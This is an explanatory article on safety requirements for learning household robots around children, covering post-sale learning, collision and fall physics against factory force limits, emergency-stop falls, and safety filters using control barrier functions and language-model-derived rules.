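# Safety requirements for learning robots that live with families and children

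## What learning household robots are and how they change after sale

A household robot is a machine that senses, decides and moves or speaks in a private home. The term covers robot vacuum cleaners, talking toys and the humanoids that several companies now sell for housework. These machines can injure people by contact, record private life and influence those who trust them. Many also change after sale, because their makers collect data from their use and update the software with it. Unlike a toaster, a learning robot may behave differently in its third year than it did when it passed its safety test. Safety requirements therefore have to cover behaviour that the robot did not have when it was sold.

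### The robots in homes and on sale

Floor cleaners are the most familiar group. A robot vacuum maps the rooms with a camera or laser scanner, plans a route, and turns away when a bumper or distance sensor detects an obstacle. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) classes robot vacuums and mowers as "limited systems".

Companion robots are household robots sold mainly for conversation, play, teaching or company. The simplest is a plush toy with a microphone, a speaker and a connection to a large language model (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) that composes its replies. Others can move around. *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (苏, 2026) describes a robot dog from China Mobile that chats, uses its camera to find lost objects and goes shopping with older people. According to *China’s UBTech unveils eerily lifelike companion robots* (Mehrotra, 2026), UBTech built the Uworld U1,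 a companion with a human face, to learn routines, recognise emotions and hold conversations.

Housework robots are the newest group, and most are not yet widely available. Isaac 1, from the start-up Weave, costs $7,999 and has no legs or fingers. Deliveries were due to begin in September 2026, only in California, according to The Next Web's *Weave’s $7,999 Isaac 1 bets home robots don’t need legs or fingers*. Tesla now aims to deliver its Optimus humanoid to customers in late 2027, as Lambert reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026).

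NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, is one example of this group. 1X opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, *NEO Home Robot*, 2025), with a six-month commitment on the monthly plan (Merritt, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, 2025). The robot is 5 feet 6 inches (168 cm) tall and weighs 66 pounds (30 kg), roughly as much as a nine-year-old child. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists a lifting limit of 154 pounds, a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second and a top hand speed of 8 metres per second. Motors pull on tendons to move the limbs, and a soft polymer lattice under a knitted suit cushions the body. NEO has two wide-angle cameras, four microphones and a built-in language model, and its memory carries context from one conversation to the next. For chores it cannot do, the owner can book a "1X Expert", an employee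 who guides the robot remotely.

It is unclear whether any paying household had received a NEO by early December 2026. 1X sold out its first year's run of 10,000 robots within five days and planned the first private deliveries for the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. At that point the factory in Hayward, California, was making robots for internal use and research. Some of them went to home testing, which was to come before any customer delivery, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. On 3 November 2026, Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* still called NEO "upcoming" and repeated the chief executive's promise that it would reach homes within the year.

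Other humanoids may have reached homes first. SUCCESS's *Home Robots Are Here* (2026) gives Panther, a 176-pound humanoid from UniX AI, as an example of robots "showing up at front doors". A business magazine's buying guide is weak evidence of actual deliveries, but it is a reason not to assume that no family lives with a humanoid yet.

### From a request to a movement

1X promises that NEO will be able to fetch things from the first day. When a parent says to a robot like this, "Bring me my tea from the kitchen," its microphones pick up the sound, and software determines whether the parent was addressing the robot. The language model then turns the sentence into a goal. Meanwhile, the robot combines camera images with its record of the surroundings: a map of the rooms, the last known place of the mug, the people in the way, and whatever it has stored about this family.

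The policy is the learned function that turns what the robot senses, and what someone has asked it to do, into actions. In many recent robots, the policy is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. 1X calls its model Redwood. The model typically outputs a short series of target positions for the joints, covering the next fraction of a second. Motion control, a faster and simpler layer of software, converts those targets into motor forces and keeps the robot upright as it moves. Whether the robot lifts a mug from the counter or tips it over, the cameras capture the new scene and the cycle repeats.

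The parts of a household robot's control system run at different speeds and can run in different places. Menik and Jayalath (2026), in *Beyond Tasks*, propose that balance and immediate reactions should run on the robot itself, while planning, long-term memory and learning that needs a lot of computation may run on separate computers. A robot built this way would keep its balance if the internet connection failed, but it might lose access to its plans and long-term memory.

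A compact way to write the middle of the chain is

a = π(o, m, g; θ)

Here *a* is the next action, π the policy, *o* the current sensor readings, *m* what the robot has stored from earlier, and *g* the goal. θ stands for the weights, the millions or billions of numbers in the neural network that are set during training. Two robots with the same θ can still act differently in the same kitchen if their memories differ.

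Sometimes a person elsewhere controls the robot in place of its policy, seeing through its cameras. This is called teleoperation. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day with NEO, an operator in a virtual-reality headset used it to load forks into a dishwasher, fold a sweater and fetch water from the fridge, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Weave's laundry-folding robot, Isaac 0, needs less human help. A specialist steps in for five to ten seconds when the robot cannot handle a garment, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*.

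Stern's trial dates from NEO's launch in 2025, and robots working without an operator have improved since. In September 2026 the humanoid maker Figure AI published a test in 30 homes not used in training. Its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and completed the whole task about 56% of the time, as 苏 reports. That is a real advance in coping with unfamiliar rooms, but even a much better rate leaves many errors once a robot works all day. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day.

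### Three kinds of learning after deployment

Learning after deployment means any change in a robot's behaviour after sale that comes from data, whether from one home or many. Companies use the word "learning" for several different processes, which the symbols above help distinguish.

**Memory and preferences.** Here *m* changes while θ stays fixed. The robot stores facts about one family, such as names, routines and where the mugs go, and uses them to make decisions. Products already do this. China Mobile's robot dog switches on the air conditioning when its owner comes in, based on the weather and the owner's habits, and accepts vague instructions such as "the way I usually have it". Jang and colleagues describe NEO's memory similarly, as a way to recall past context and adapt its responses over time. Because these entries are stored separately, an engineer can in principle read, correct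 or delete them, which is harder to do with information a network has absorbed into its weights.

**Fleet learning.** In fleet learning, a company pools data from many customers' robots to train one model, then sends that model back to every robot as an update, which changes θ. Teleoperation supplies some of the best training data. While an operator unloads a dishwasher through NEO, the system can record the camera views and the hand movements the operator commanded, and a network can then learn to produce the same movements from the same views. Компьютерра describes each Expert session as a training example and compares the scheme to Tesla's use of customers' journeys to train its driving software. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, says the company cannot improve the product without customers' data.

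This kind of learning has also reached products. Weave sends its robots a new model every week and uses data from deployed machines to make them more autonomous, according to Sacra's *Weave Robotics*, a market-research profile. The Next Web reported that Weave would not tell reporters whether footage from inside people's homes trains the robot. After a weekly update, a family's robot can behave differently because of what happened in other people's houses, even if it has met nothing new in theirs.

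**Changes to the weights from one home.** In the third case, the robot keeps training its own network on what happens around it, so its θ diverges from the θ in every other robot of the same model. This is still at the research stage for the large networks that now control robots. Menik and Jayalath list continual learning during long deployments as an open question. They think a pet-like robot would be well suited to studying it, because it is active all day and its owners naturally praise it, correct it and show it things. They offer no measurements, and they say researchers should test whether the approach produces stable and recognisable behaviour rather than assume it does.

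Earlier household robots learned in simpler ways. Sony's robot dog AIBO had learning and developmental mechanisms that changed its behaviour over time, although engineers had designed most of its repertoire by hand. Some current marketing sounds as if it describes the third kind of learning, but probably does not. 1X lists "AI based" continuous adaptation among NEO's features, but under calibration, which concerns how accurately the robot estimates the state of its joints and sensors. 1X has also announced that NEO is "starting to learn on its own" using a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in a scene. That claim is about how the company's models acquire skills, and is not evidence that a robot in one customer's house retrains itself on that family.

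Cost may keep things this way for some time. According to 苏, Liu Shaoshan, who directs a research centre for embodied intelligence in Shenzhen, believes that companies cannot train a separate system for every household and will compete mainly on how quickly one general system adapts to new tasks. If Liu is right, most families will encounter the first two kinds of learning, used together, well before the third.

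### Why a home is harder than a factory

Most working robots are still industrial machines that repeat one task. Rachman and colleagues cite a count of about five million in use. Conventional factories protect people mostly by keeping them away from the robots. A fence or light barrier surrounds the arm, workers receive training, and the employer decides who may come near. Parts also arrive in the same position under the same lighting.

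Homes are cluttered, and things in them move from day to day. Компьютерра gives the examples of a cat asleep on a keyboard, a sock under the sofa and cups moved to another cupboard overnight. Older people, children and pets may walk into the robot's working area at any moment, and no one has trained them to stay clear or to find the stop button. Some are dependent household members, meaning children, or adults who rely on others because of age, illness, dementia or disability. Some robots had trouble even with the conditions at a trade fair in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, according to 苏. The crowd disrupted a robot dog's demonstration of finding a lost object, and another robot stopped responding properly.

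People in the home also differ in what they have consented to. A buyer accepts the terms of sale, and 1X requires its first customers to agree that an employee may see them and their home through the robot's cameras. A bystander is someone in the home, such as a child, a guest or a carer, whom the robot senses or affects but who did not buy it or accept its terms. The Robot Report noted that NEO's promised privacy features include no-go zones and face blurring. A visiting grandparent may not know that these features exist.

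Companies disagree about whether learning robots should start in homes. Huang Qingqiu, a co-founder of the Chinese firm 墨奇智能, calls the home the end point for such robots and wants them to gain experience first in hotels and serviced flats. Børnich argues the reverse, and in a podcast interview that Oitzman summarised, he stressed designing robots for homes to gather diverse training data. Both have a point about data, since hotel rooms resemble one another far more than family kitchens do. The safety consequences are unequal, however, because Børnich's approach exposes the first buyers' families to the robots' early mistakes, while Huang's exposes staff whom an employer can train.

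### Hazard, risk, requirement and misuse

In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as hot tea in a parent's mug or a robot hand that can move at 8 metres per second. A *risk* combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Hot tea poses little risk in an empty flat but much more where a toddler plays on the kitchen floor, so a maker cannot work out the risk of a household robot from the machine alone.

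A *safety requirement* is a checkable condition that the product must meet to keep a risk acceptably low. "The robot shall be safe around children" is inadequate because no test could show whether a robot meets it. "The robot shall not carry an open container of liquid hotter than a stated temperature while a person is within a stated distance" is closer, provided that it comes with a test method and a tolerated failure rate. A requirement for a learning robot must also specify whether it applies only to the version on sale or to every later θ and every *m* that a family may build up. Standards such as ISO 13482, which covers robots that work close to people outside industry, contain requirements of this general kind.

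*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that the maker did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. Children will sit on a robot vacuum, hang from a humanoid's arm, or ask it to lift a younger brother, whose weight is well within NEO's limit. The maker cannot dismiss such acts as the family's fault, because they are predictable. A robot that learns can also be misused through its training. If it takes praise and correction as training signals, a six-year-old who laughs and claps each time it drops something is teaching it to drop things, and a maker who sells the robot to families should expect this to happen.

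## Limiting injury when a robot touches, traps or falls on a child

A robot's moving body can injure a child in four main ways. In a collision, the robot hits a child who is free to move away, and the harm depends on the speed, the two masses, the hardness of the surfaces and the part of the body struck. In trapping, a wall, floor or piece of furniture stops the child from moving away, so the child's body absorbs the robot's motion and the motors may keep pushing. Pinching is a small-scale form of trapping in which a finger slips into the gap of a closing elbow or gripper, and the injury depends on the width of the gap, the sharpness of its edges and the strength of the motor. When a robot falls on a child, gravity supplies the energy, so a robot that was standing still can do more damage than one that was walking.

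### How hard a walking robot hits

Engineers often estimate the force of a collision by treating the robot and the person as two masses with a spring between them. The spring stands for the give in the person's body and in any padding. For masses m₁ and m₂ that meet at a relative speed v, with a contact stiffness k:

μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

E = ½μv²

F = v√(μk)

Here μ is the reduced mass, the single mass that would produce the same collision against a fixed object. E is the energy that goes into squeezing the spring, and F is the peak force. The force formula comes from setting E equal to ½kx², the energy in the spring at its greatest compression x, and using F = kx.

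If NEO, which weighs 30 kg, walks into a standing 15 kg child (roughly a three-year-old) at the 1.4 m/s walking speed that 1X lists, the reduced mass is 10 kg and the energy is about 10 joules. If the child's back is against a wall, the wall holds them in place, so they behave like an object of unlimited mass. The reduced mass rises to 30 kg and the energy triples to about 29 joules.

1X also lists a running speed of 6.2 m/s for NEO, with no separate indoor limit. A collision at that speed would transfer about 190 joules to the free-standing child. The limbs can move faster than the body, as in the filmed kick by a Unitree robot. If NEO's hand and forearm act like a mass of 1 kg (an assumption, since 1X gives no figure), a hand at its top speed of 8 m/s transfers about 30 joules to a free-standing child, about the same as when the whole robot walks a child into a wall.

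A fall is far worse. With its centre of mass 0.85 m above the floor, about half its height, NEO releases about 250 joules as it topples (30 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.85 m). The top of a rigid pole of the same height would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, puts the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg, which by the same estimate gives about 530 joules. A child underneath would absorb only part of this energy, and the floor would absorb the rest. But the robot's weight stays on the child after the impact, and the study group warns of fallen robots trapping pets, toddlers and elderly people. Half of NEO's weight on a child's chest would be a steady force of about 147 newtons.

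The collision model treats each body as one solid lump, although only part of a jointed robot's mass acts at the point of contact. It also ignores damping in the tissue and assumes the motors do not push.

Crash tests give some idea of the formula's error. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a wheeled robot with a hard nylon bumper into a 15 kg child dummy. The robot weighed 60 kg alone and 133 kg with an adult dummy on board. At 3.1 m/s, the peak forces on the child dummy's chest were 1,260 and 1,270 newtons. Using the stiffness of an adult chest, the formula gives about 1,700 and 1,800 newtons, which is 35 to 42% too high. It correctly predicts, though, that doubling the robot's mass makes hardly any difference to the force when the child is free to move.

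### The force limits made for factories

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share space with workers, set limits on force and pressure for each region of the body. Oitzman reported that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, incorporates its content. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the limits. Most are twice as high for a brief impact as for clamping, where the force persists. The guidance also gives a spring stiffness for each region, for use in measuring devices. These stiffness values can be used directly in the formula.

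The table compares the adult limits with the forces calculated for NEO at 1.4 m/s, all in newtons. The chest and abdomen rows use the child's full mass of 15 kg, and the face and forehead rows use 2.7 kg, the mass of the crash dummy's head.

| Body region | Stiffness (N/mm) | Limit, clamping | Limit, brief impact | Child free to move | Child against a wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 25 | 140 | 280 | 700 | 1,210 |
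| Abdomen | 10 | 110 | 220 | 440 | 770 |
| Face | 75 | 65 | none | 600 | 2,100 |
| Forehead | 150 | 130 | none | 850 | 2,970 |

Every calculated force is above its limit. The chest force is still about 500 newtons after scaling it down to match the crash tests, though NEO's soft body should lower it further. By the same formula, NEO would have to slow to about 0.56 m/s to stay within the chest limit for a free-standing child, and to about 0.32 m/s near a wall.

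No such speed exists for the head. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute that tests the contact limits on volunteers, states that the rules do not permit any impact to the head or neck. DGUV tells factories to lay out the workplace so that robots cannot touch anyone's head, even under foreseeable misuse. A factory can do that by mounting an arm low and fencing off part of its reach. A humanoid with human proportions has hands that hang at about the height of a three-year-old's chest and face, and the layout of a living room cannot keep them away from the child's head.

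The factory limits are set around the onset of pain and the most minor injuries, so a robot can exceed them without seriously injuring a child. Paez-Granados and Billard found no significant risk of serious chest injury at 1.0 or 1.5 m/s. At 3.1 m/s, they estimated the risk at 32% for the 60 kg robot and 51% for the 133 kg one.

The contact limits also do not legally bind a household robot. The published scope of ISO 10218 part 2 (ISO, 2025) excludes consumer products and any hazard that arises "when the public or non-working adults have access". Prather and Keller also object that the limits were designed for a single fixed arm and a worker who collaborates with it on purpose, and that nobody yet knows the equivalent values for a humanoid. The limits are still the most detailed benchmark available, but meeting them does not show that a robot is safe for a toddler.

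### Who the limits describe

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz experiment, which DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises. The researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. They held one body part still at a time and pressed on it with a small square plunger with rounded edges, increasing the force at an almost constant rate. The pain threshold was the lowest pressure that the volunteer felt as pain. The team measured 29 points on the body three times each and recorded 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements.

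Pain thresholds varied widely between volunteers. At the chewing muscle, the median was 66 newtons per square centimetre, and the middle 80% of volunteers ranged from 34 to 182. The standard-setters chose the third quartile, 110, as the limit for that point, so about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below the pressure it allows.

Researchers at DGUV's own institute derived the force limits separately, from 180 published sources, aiming to stay below the lowest grade on the injury scale used in crash research. The rule that doubles most limits for brief impacts is based on two older publications. DGUV considers all these values conservative for healthy adults at work, but says the Mainz results do not readily transfer to people who are ill.

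The experiment included no children. Age made little difference among the volunteers, but that says nothing about a three-year-old, whose body differs in ways that matter here:

- The crash dummy's head makes up 18% of its body mass, against about 6% in an adult. A young child's skull is also thinner, and in infancy its bones have not yet joined.
- That heavy head sits on a weak neck. At 3.1 m/s Paez-Granados and Billard put the risk of serious neck injury in a child at 20%.
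- A smaller finger takes the same force over a smaller area. A clamping force of 140 newtons, the limit for hands and fingers, spread over 1 cm² gives a pressure below every adult limit for the hand. Over half that area it gives 280 newtons per square centimetre, above the limit at most points on the hand. Small fingers also fit into gaps that an adult's cannot enter.

There is little direct evidence about children. Car-safety engineers have crash-test dummies that represent children of several ages, but they set most of the injury thresholds by scaling adult values for differences in size, bone stiffness and tissue strength. Paez-Granados and Billard also scaled adult values, and they note that researchers have not agreed on injury probabilities for children, so their percentages are informed estimates.

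Even the choice of measure can change the verdict on a robot. The usual one for the head is the head injury criterion, or HIC:

HIC = max { (t₂ − t₁) × [average of a from t₁ to t₂]^2.5 }

Here *a* is the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity, and the time window is at most 15 milliseconds. A value of 500 corresponds to roughly a 5% chance of serious injury. In the crash tests, hits to the child dummy's head gave values of 10 at 1.0 m/s, 44 at 1.5 m/s and 549 at 3.1 m/s. The low values near walking pace do not rule out skull fracture. Paez-Granados and Billard also simulated fracture, which they judged by peak acceleration and force, and found a 5% risk at 1.41 m/s, almost exactly NEO's walking speed. 1X advertises an HIC below 250 for NEO, but its specification omits the impact speed and the size of the head, so the figure is not enough to judge whether the robot is safe around a small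 child.

The most worrying result of the crash tests was that in 7 of the 14 child tests, some at low speed, the dummy fell and hit its head on the concrete hard enough to make a serious injury more likely than not. Real falls may do less harm, because dummies do not put out their hands and many homes have softer floors. But a robot could respect every force limit and still cause a head injury, because a small child is easy to push over. A rigid 15 kg figure whose feet reach 8 cm in the direction of the push tips at a steady force of about 18 newtons at chest height, an eighth of the clamping limit for the chest.

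### What a designer can change

Low mass helps mainly when a robot traps or falls on a child, because the energy then grows in direct proportion to the robot's mass. It helps less in an ordinary collision. If a 66 kg robot replaced NEO in the example, the reduced mass would rise only from 10 to 12 kg. In Paez-Granados and Billard's simulations of head impacts, the robot's mass made little difference above 20 kg, and the risk dropped substantially only below 10 kg.

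Soft covers reduce the stiffness k, and a quarter of the stiffness gives half the peak force. In the same simulations, replacing nylon with rubber cut the HIC by up to 93%, while carbon fibre made injuries about 15% worse. Prather and Keller found that nearly all current humanoids have hard shells; the exceptions are those from 1X and Clone. The protection padding can give is limited by its thickness. To absorb 10 joules without exceeding 280 newtons, the padding and the child's chest together must give by about 7 cm. If the child is against a wall, they must give by 21 cm, which would require a cover too thick for a robot anyone will sell. DGUV adds that a soft surface can keep the pressure on the skin low while the force still overloads deeper tissue, so a robot has to meet limits on both pressure and force.

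Tendon drives make the limbs lighter because the heavy motors can sit near the trunk. They can also avoid the high gear ratios of many robot joints, which make the joints harder to push because the motor inertia felt at the joint grows with the square of the ratio. 1X says that NEO's joints are easy to push back and that its covers leave no gaps that could pinch a finger. The hands can still trap a finger, even with covers, because they must be able to close around objects such as mugs.

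Torque limits cap how hard the motors can push, which matters most when the robot traps a child. NEO can lift 154 pounds, so in some postures it can exert nearly 690 newtons, about five times the clamping limit for an adult's chest. A household robot needs a much lower cap for most tasks. DGUV counts such a cap in a safety test only if the maker has built it as a *safety function*, which a single fault in the electronics or software cannot disable. A limit that exists only in the learned policy would not qualify.

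Contact sensing lets a robot stop or pull back when it touches someone, but whether it reacts in time depends on which part of the body it touches. In the two-mass model, the force on a child's chest peaks after about 31 milliseconds, and on the forehead after about 6. A robot that needs 20 milliseconds to react could soften a blow to the chest, but it would be too late to reduce the peak force on the head, though it could still release a trapped child.

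To protect the head, then, the robot has to slow down before it makes contact. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 papers, reports that many recent studies of humanoid safety concern this kind of avoidance, using cameras and other sensors. The distances required are long for a home. Suppose a robot walking at 1.4 m/s takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². It needs 0.9 seconds and nearly 0.8 m to stop, and in that time a child running towards it at 1.5 m/s covers more than 1.3 m. The robot would have to begin slowing when the child was about 2.1 m away. In a small kitchen, it would therefore spend most of its time at its lowest speed whenever a child was present. That is a real drawback for the buyer, but Paez-Granados and Billard found that limiting speed was the most effective measure, ahead of the choice of material.

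A checkable requirement could combine these points by having a test laboratory run the robot into a 15 kg dummy, both free-standing and against a wall, at the highest speed the robot's safety functions allow near a person. The robot would fail if any force exceeded a limit set for children, or if the dummy fell over. ISO (2020) provides part of the groundwork, with methods for measuring collision injury and contact force in personal care robots. It advises care in using them, because too few laboratories had the equipment to check whether they would all get the same result.

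### Why an emergency stop can cause a fall

The usual emergency stop cuts the power. This works well for an industrial arm, which is bolted to the floor and has brakes that hold its joints. But a two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance. To stand still without those corrections, its centre of mass must be above the *support polygon*, the area enclosed by its points of contact with the floor, which changes with every step. Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid may be unsafe even with every joint braked and unpowered, and they advise engineers to assume that any locked pose is unstable. A rigid pole of NEO's height, starting from a five-degree lean, reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds. A parent who presses the button because the robot is bending over a toddler might make it fall on the toddler.

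The study group offers a scale of responses to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power, as an example for a future standards committee:

- Level 0: the robot cuts power to all its parts at once.
- Level 1: brakes absorb the energy of its movement.
- Level 2: the robot curls up to reduce the area it could hit, whatever is around it.
- Level 3: it checks its surroundings, then plans and carries out a move to a safe position. At level 3-1 the joints keep enough reserve power to do this after the main supply fails.
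- Level 4: it always moves in such a way that a sudden collapse would not endanger anyone nearby.

In a family home, level 2 could trap a child who is hugging the robot's leg. Level 3 depends on cameras and software that may have caused the emergency. Level 4 avoids that weakness but rules out useful work, since a robot leaning over a cot can hardly guarantee that it would fall away from it. A legged robot that works close to children probably needs at least level 3-1 and a ban on tasks that place it above a child.

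The study group also sketches a simpler rule based on distance. The robot would keep a clear zone around itself with a radius equal to its own height, adjusted for its current speed. If someone entered the zone, the robot would put both feet on the floor, stop stepping and hold a pose from which it would fall away from that person. For NEO, the zone would be almost 3.4 m across. Few kitchens have that much free floor, and a robot that stops whenever someone comes close cannot hand anything to anyone. Prather and Keller present the radius as an illustration, not as a recommended requirement.

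It is also hard to prove that these measures work. Engineers normally rate a safety function by how often its parts fail dangerously per hour, but a humanoid can step on a toy and fall over with every part working. The study group therefore wants standards to measure how often the robot succeeds in realistic conditions, as developers of self-driving cars do. In one suggested test, testers would unbalance the robot and record the impact forces and its final position. Another would check whether it can fall in a chosen direction. The group also suggests airbags and a low centre of mass to reduce the harm when the robot loses its balance.

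A robot on a broad wheeled base avoids much of the problem because it normally stays upright when the power goes off, although a heavy load on an outstretched arm can still tip it. Existing rules offer little help with legged robots. ISO 13482 requires makers to minimise instability but relies on stability tests designed for wheelchairs. ISO had just begun work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that balance actively, when the study group reported in September 2025, but it covers only industrial robots.

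## Recognising hazards in household tasks

A robot can respect every contact limit and still injure a child through the things it handles. It might spill tea while reaching over a toddler, leave a kitchen knife on a low table, put a grandmother's pill case on a shelf that a child can reach, or start the microwave with a metal cup inside. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues note in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) that more than half of preventable deaths in the United States happen at home, mostly from falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. Collision avoidance offers little protection against most of these. The robot also needs to determine what a container holds, how hot or sharp an object is, and who might get hold of it later.

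### When a task changes or fails

Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, argue that a household robot should meet its safety requirements even in situations it wasn't prepared for, including when it cannot finish a task. They call this open-world safety. A robot that fails to deliver a hot drink, for instance, should still put it down away from people. Tsai and colleagues want tests to count such "safe non-completion" separately from unsafe failure and needless refusal. Published results rarely allow this. For example, Figure's 56% completion rate in unfamiliar homes does not show whether the failed tasks ended with a half-folded towel or a broken glass.

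One example is a request to move a desk lamp whose cord has looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. By moving the lamp, the robot can pull the pitcher onto the floor without touching it.

If a robot moving a lamp checks only the gap between its arm and a nearby pitcher, it may find the path clear, lift the lamp and tighten a cord that is caught on the pitcher. Tsai and colleagues propose that the robot first identify the unknown fact on which safety depends, here the path of the cord, then look from another angle or ask the owner. If it still can't see the cord, it should act as though the pitcher might be attached, or leave the lamp alone.

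The robot may also lose track of what happened earlier. Suppose it notices the cord, but someone calls it away to another job. When it comes back, it may rely on a check it made before the interruption, or it may have dropped the cord from its memory as irrelevant to the other job. Similarly, a robot that wipes up paint and stops halfway through rinsing the cloth might later wipe a pale chair with it, because its task log lists the cloth as clean. A robot with the same fault could also put a knife down on a low table to deal with another request and leave it there. Tsai and colleagues want the restriction on an object to stay in place until the robot has fresh evidence that the object is safe, or until someone with the authority lifts it.

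Finally, the robot may notice the danger too late to respond safely. Once the cord is taut, an abrupt stop keeps the tension on the pitcher, and setting the lamp down takes time and free space. The right way to stop also depends on the load. In an experiment that Tsai and colleagues cite, a fixed Franka arm (a common research robot) carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds when its controller did not account for the liquid, which tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller did account for the liquid, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the tilt was 5.3 degrees. A robot carrying tea towards a child therefore has to begin braking earlier than one with empty hands.

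Tsai and colleagues respond to the objection that more capable robots will solve these problems without a separate safety agenda. They agree that better perception and memory help with safety as well as with chores, but argue that a robot must still avoid harm when a chore is beyond its ability and it fails. This seems right, and it applies to any robot that sometimes fails.

One weakness of the argument is that it concerns only specified requirements. "Do not spill hot liquid on a person" is specific enough to test but does not protect the pitcher. A broader rule such as "Do no damage" covers the pitcher, but a laboratory could hardly test it. Tsai and colleagues also assume that the robot has enough information, time and control to act safely, though it may have none of these when a toddler runs around a corner.

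### How a safety filter works

A safety filter checks each action that the policy proposes and blocks or alters the unsafe ones. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, written h(x). Here x is the state of the robot, such as its position, and h is a safety margin that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. If a robot carrying hot tea must keep the mug out of a zone around a toddler, h can be the distance in metres from the mug to the edge of that zone. Many times a second, the filter repeats four steps:

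1. It receives the proposed action, for example a velocity for the hand.
2. It uses a model of the robot's mechanics to calculate how fast the margin would change, dh/dt, if the motors carried out the action.
3. It checks whether dh/dt ≥ −αh(x).
4. If so, the action goes to the motors unchanged. If not, the filter finds the closest action that does meet the condition and sends that.

The margin h, the mug's distance from the zone, may shrink no faster than α times its current size. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder et al., 2026) sets α to 0.25 per second, so the mug may approach the zone at up to 0.5 m/s from 2 m away, at up to 0.1 m/s from 40 cm away, and not at all at the edge. If the robot always moved the mug at the maximum permitted speed, the margin would follow h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it.

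The condition guarantees that a robot that starts in a safe state stays in safe states, whatever the policy outputs. This guarantee does not depend on how the policy works, so it holds even if the policy drifts as it learns. *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (2026) applies this by using a separate layer to check the learned model's proposed movements against the measured shape of the surroundings. Engineers can therefore replace the model without relying on the new one for safe navigation.

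The guarantee depends on assumptions that can easily fail in a home. The function h has to describe the real hazard, and the model of the mechanics has to be accurate, even when the robot carries a full mug across a wet floor. The robot must also have an acceptable action available at every moment. Ravichandran and colleagues worked with a four-legged robot that could always stand still, but a humanoid in mid-step may not be able to. They also assume that new camera data never places the robot's present position inside an unsafe region, but this happens when a child appears from behind a door.

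A child in plain view can cause trouble too, because the child's movement shrinks the margin. If a child runs at the robot at 1.5 m/s and α is 0.25, standing still satisfies the condition only while the margin is at least 6 m. Below that, the robot would have to back away with the tea. Raising α to 2 cuts this minimum margin to 0.75 m, but it also permits the late, hard braking that spills drinks.

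### Getting the rules from a language model

A barrier function can enforce a rule such as "keep hot drinks away from children" only once the rule is expressed as a region of space. Engineers cannot define these regions in advance for every object in every home, so several research groups now use language models for the task.

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a filter of this kind for a Franka arm. Cameras scan the scene and software labels the objects. The system then uses the language model GPT-4o to answer short questions about the held object and each thing near it. For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers are that the cup must not pass above the laptop, that the arm should be cautious near it, and that the cup must stay upright. The filter represents "above" as a solid shape that extends upwards from the laptop, and h measures the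 margin to that shape. For "caution", it lowers the speed at which the arm may approach. For "upright", it adds a penalty on turning the hand, which it weighs against following the command. The barrier guarantee therefore does not cover tilting, which is how most drinks spill.

Ravichandran and colleagues' system, CORE, does something similar for a walking robot. A vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and outputs text) marks regions in the camera image as safe or unsafe, using the four relations "on", "near", "around" and "between". For example, it marks the area "around" a wet-floor sign as unsafe. A second network finds the sign in the image, and the software uses depth measurements to place the unsafe region on a floor map, from which it calculates h.

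Neither system could handle the lamp, because neither can express that moving one object will drag another. CORE's relations describe where the robot may go, and the arm's rules describe where the held object may go.

### What happened on real robots

Brunke and colleagues recorded 40 arm movements, with a person controlling the arm remotely, in each of three conditions: no filter, a filter that only prevented collisions, and the full filter. The table shows the average share of time the arm broke at least one rule, for five of the eight combinations of object and scene.

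| Held object | Objects nearby | No filter | Collision filter | Full filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge | Books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water | Books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Cup of water | Laptop, books | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Lit candle | Balloons, paper towel | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Knife | Balloons, paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The collision filter was enough for the sponge but nearly useless for the candle. When learned policies controlled the arm in a kitchen, the full filter also stopped it from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove. The filter did not slow operators down in a small study of moving bottles. They completed 132 moves an hour with it and 120 without.

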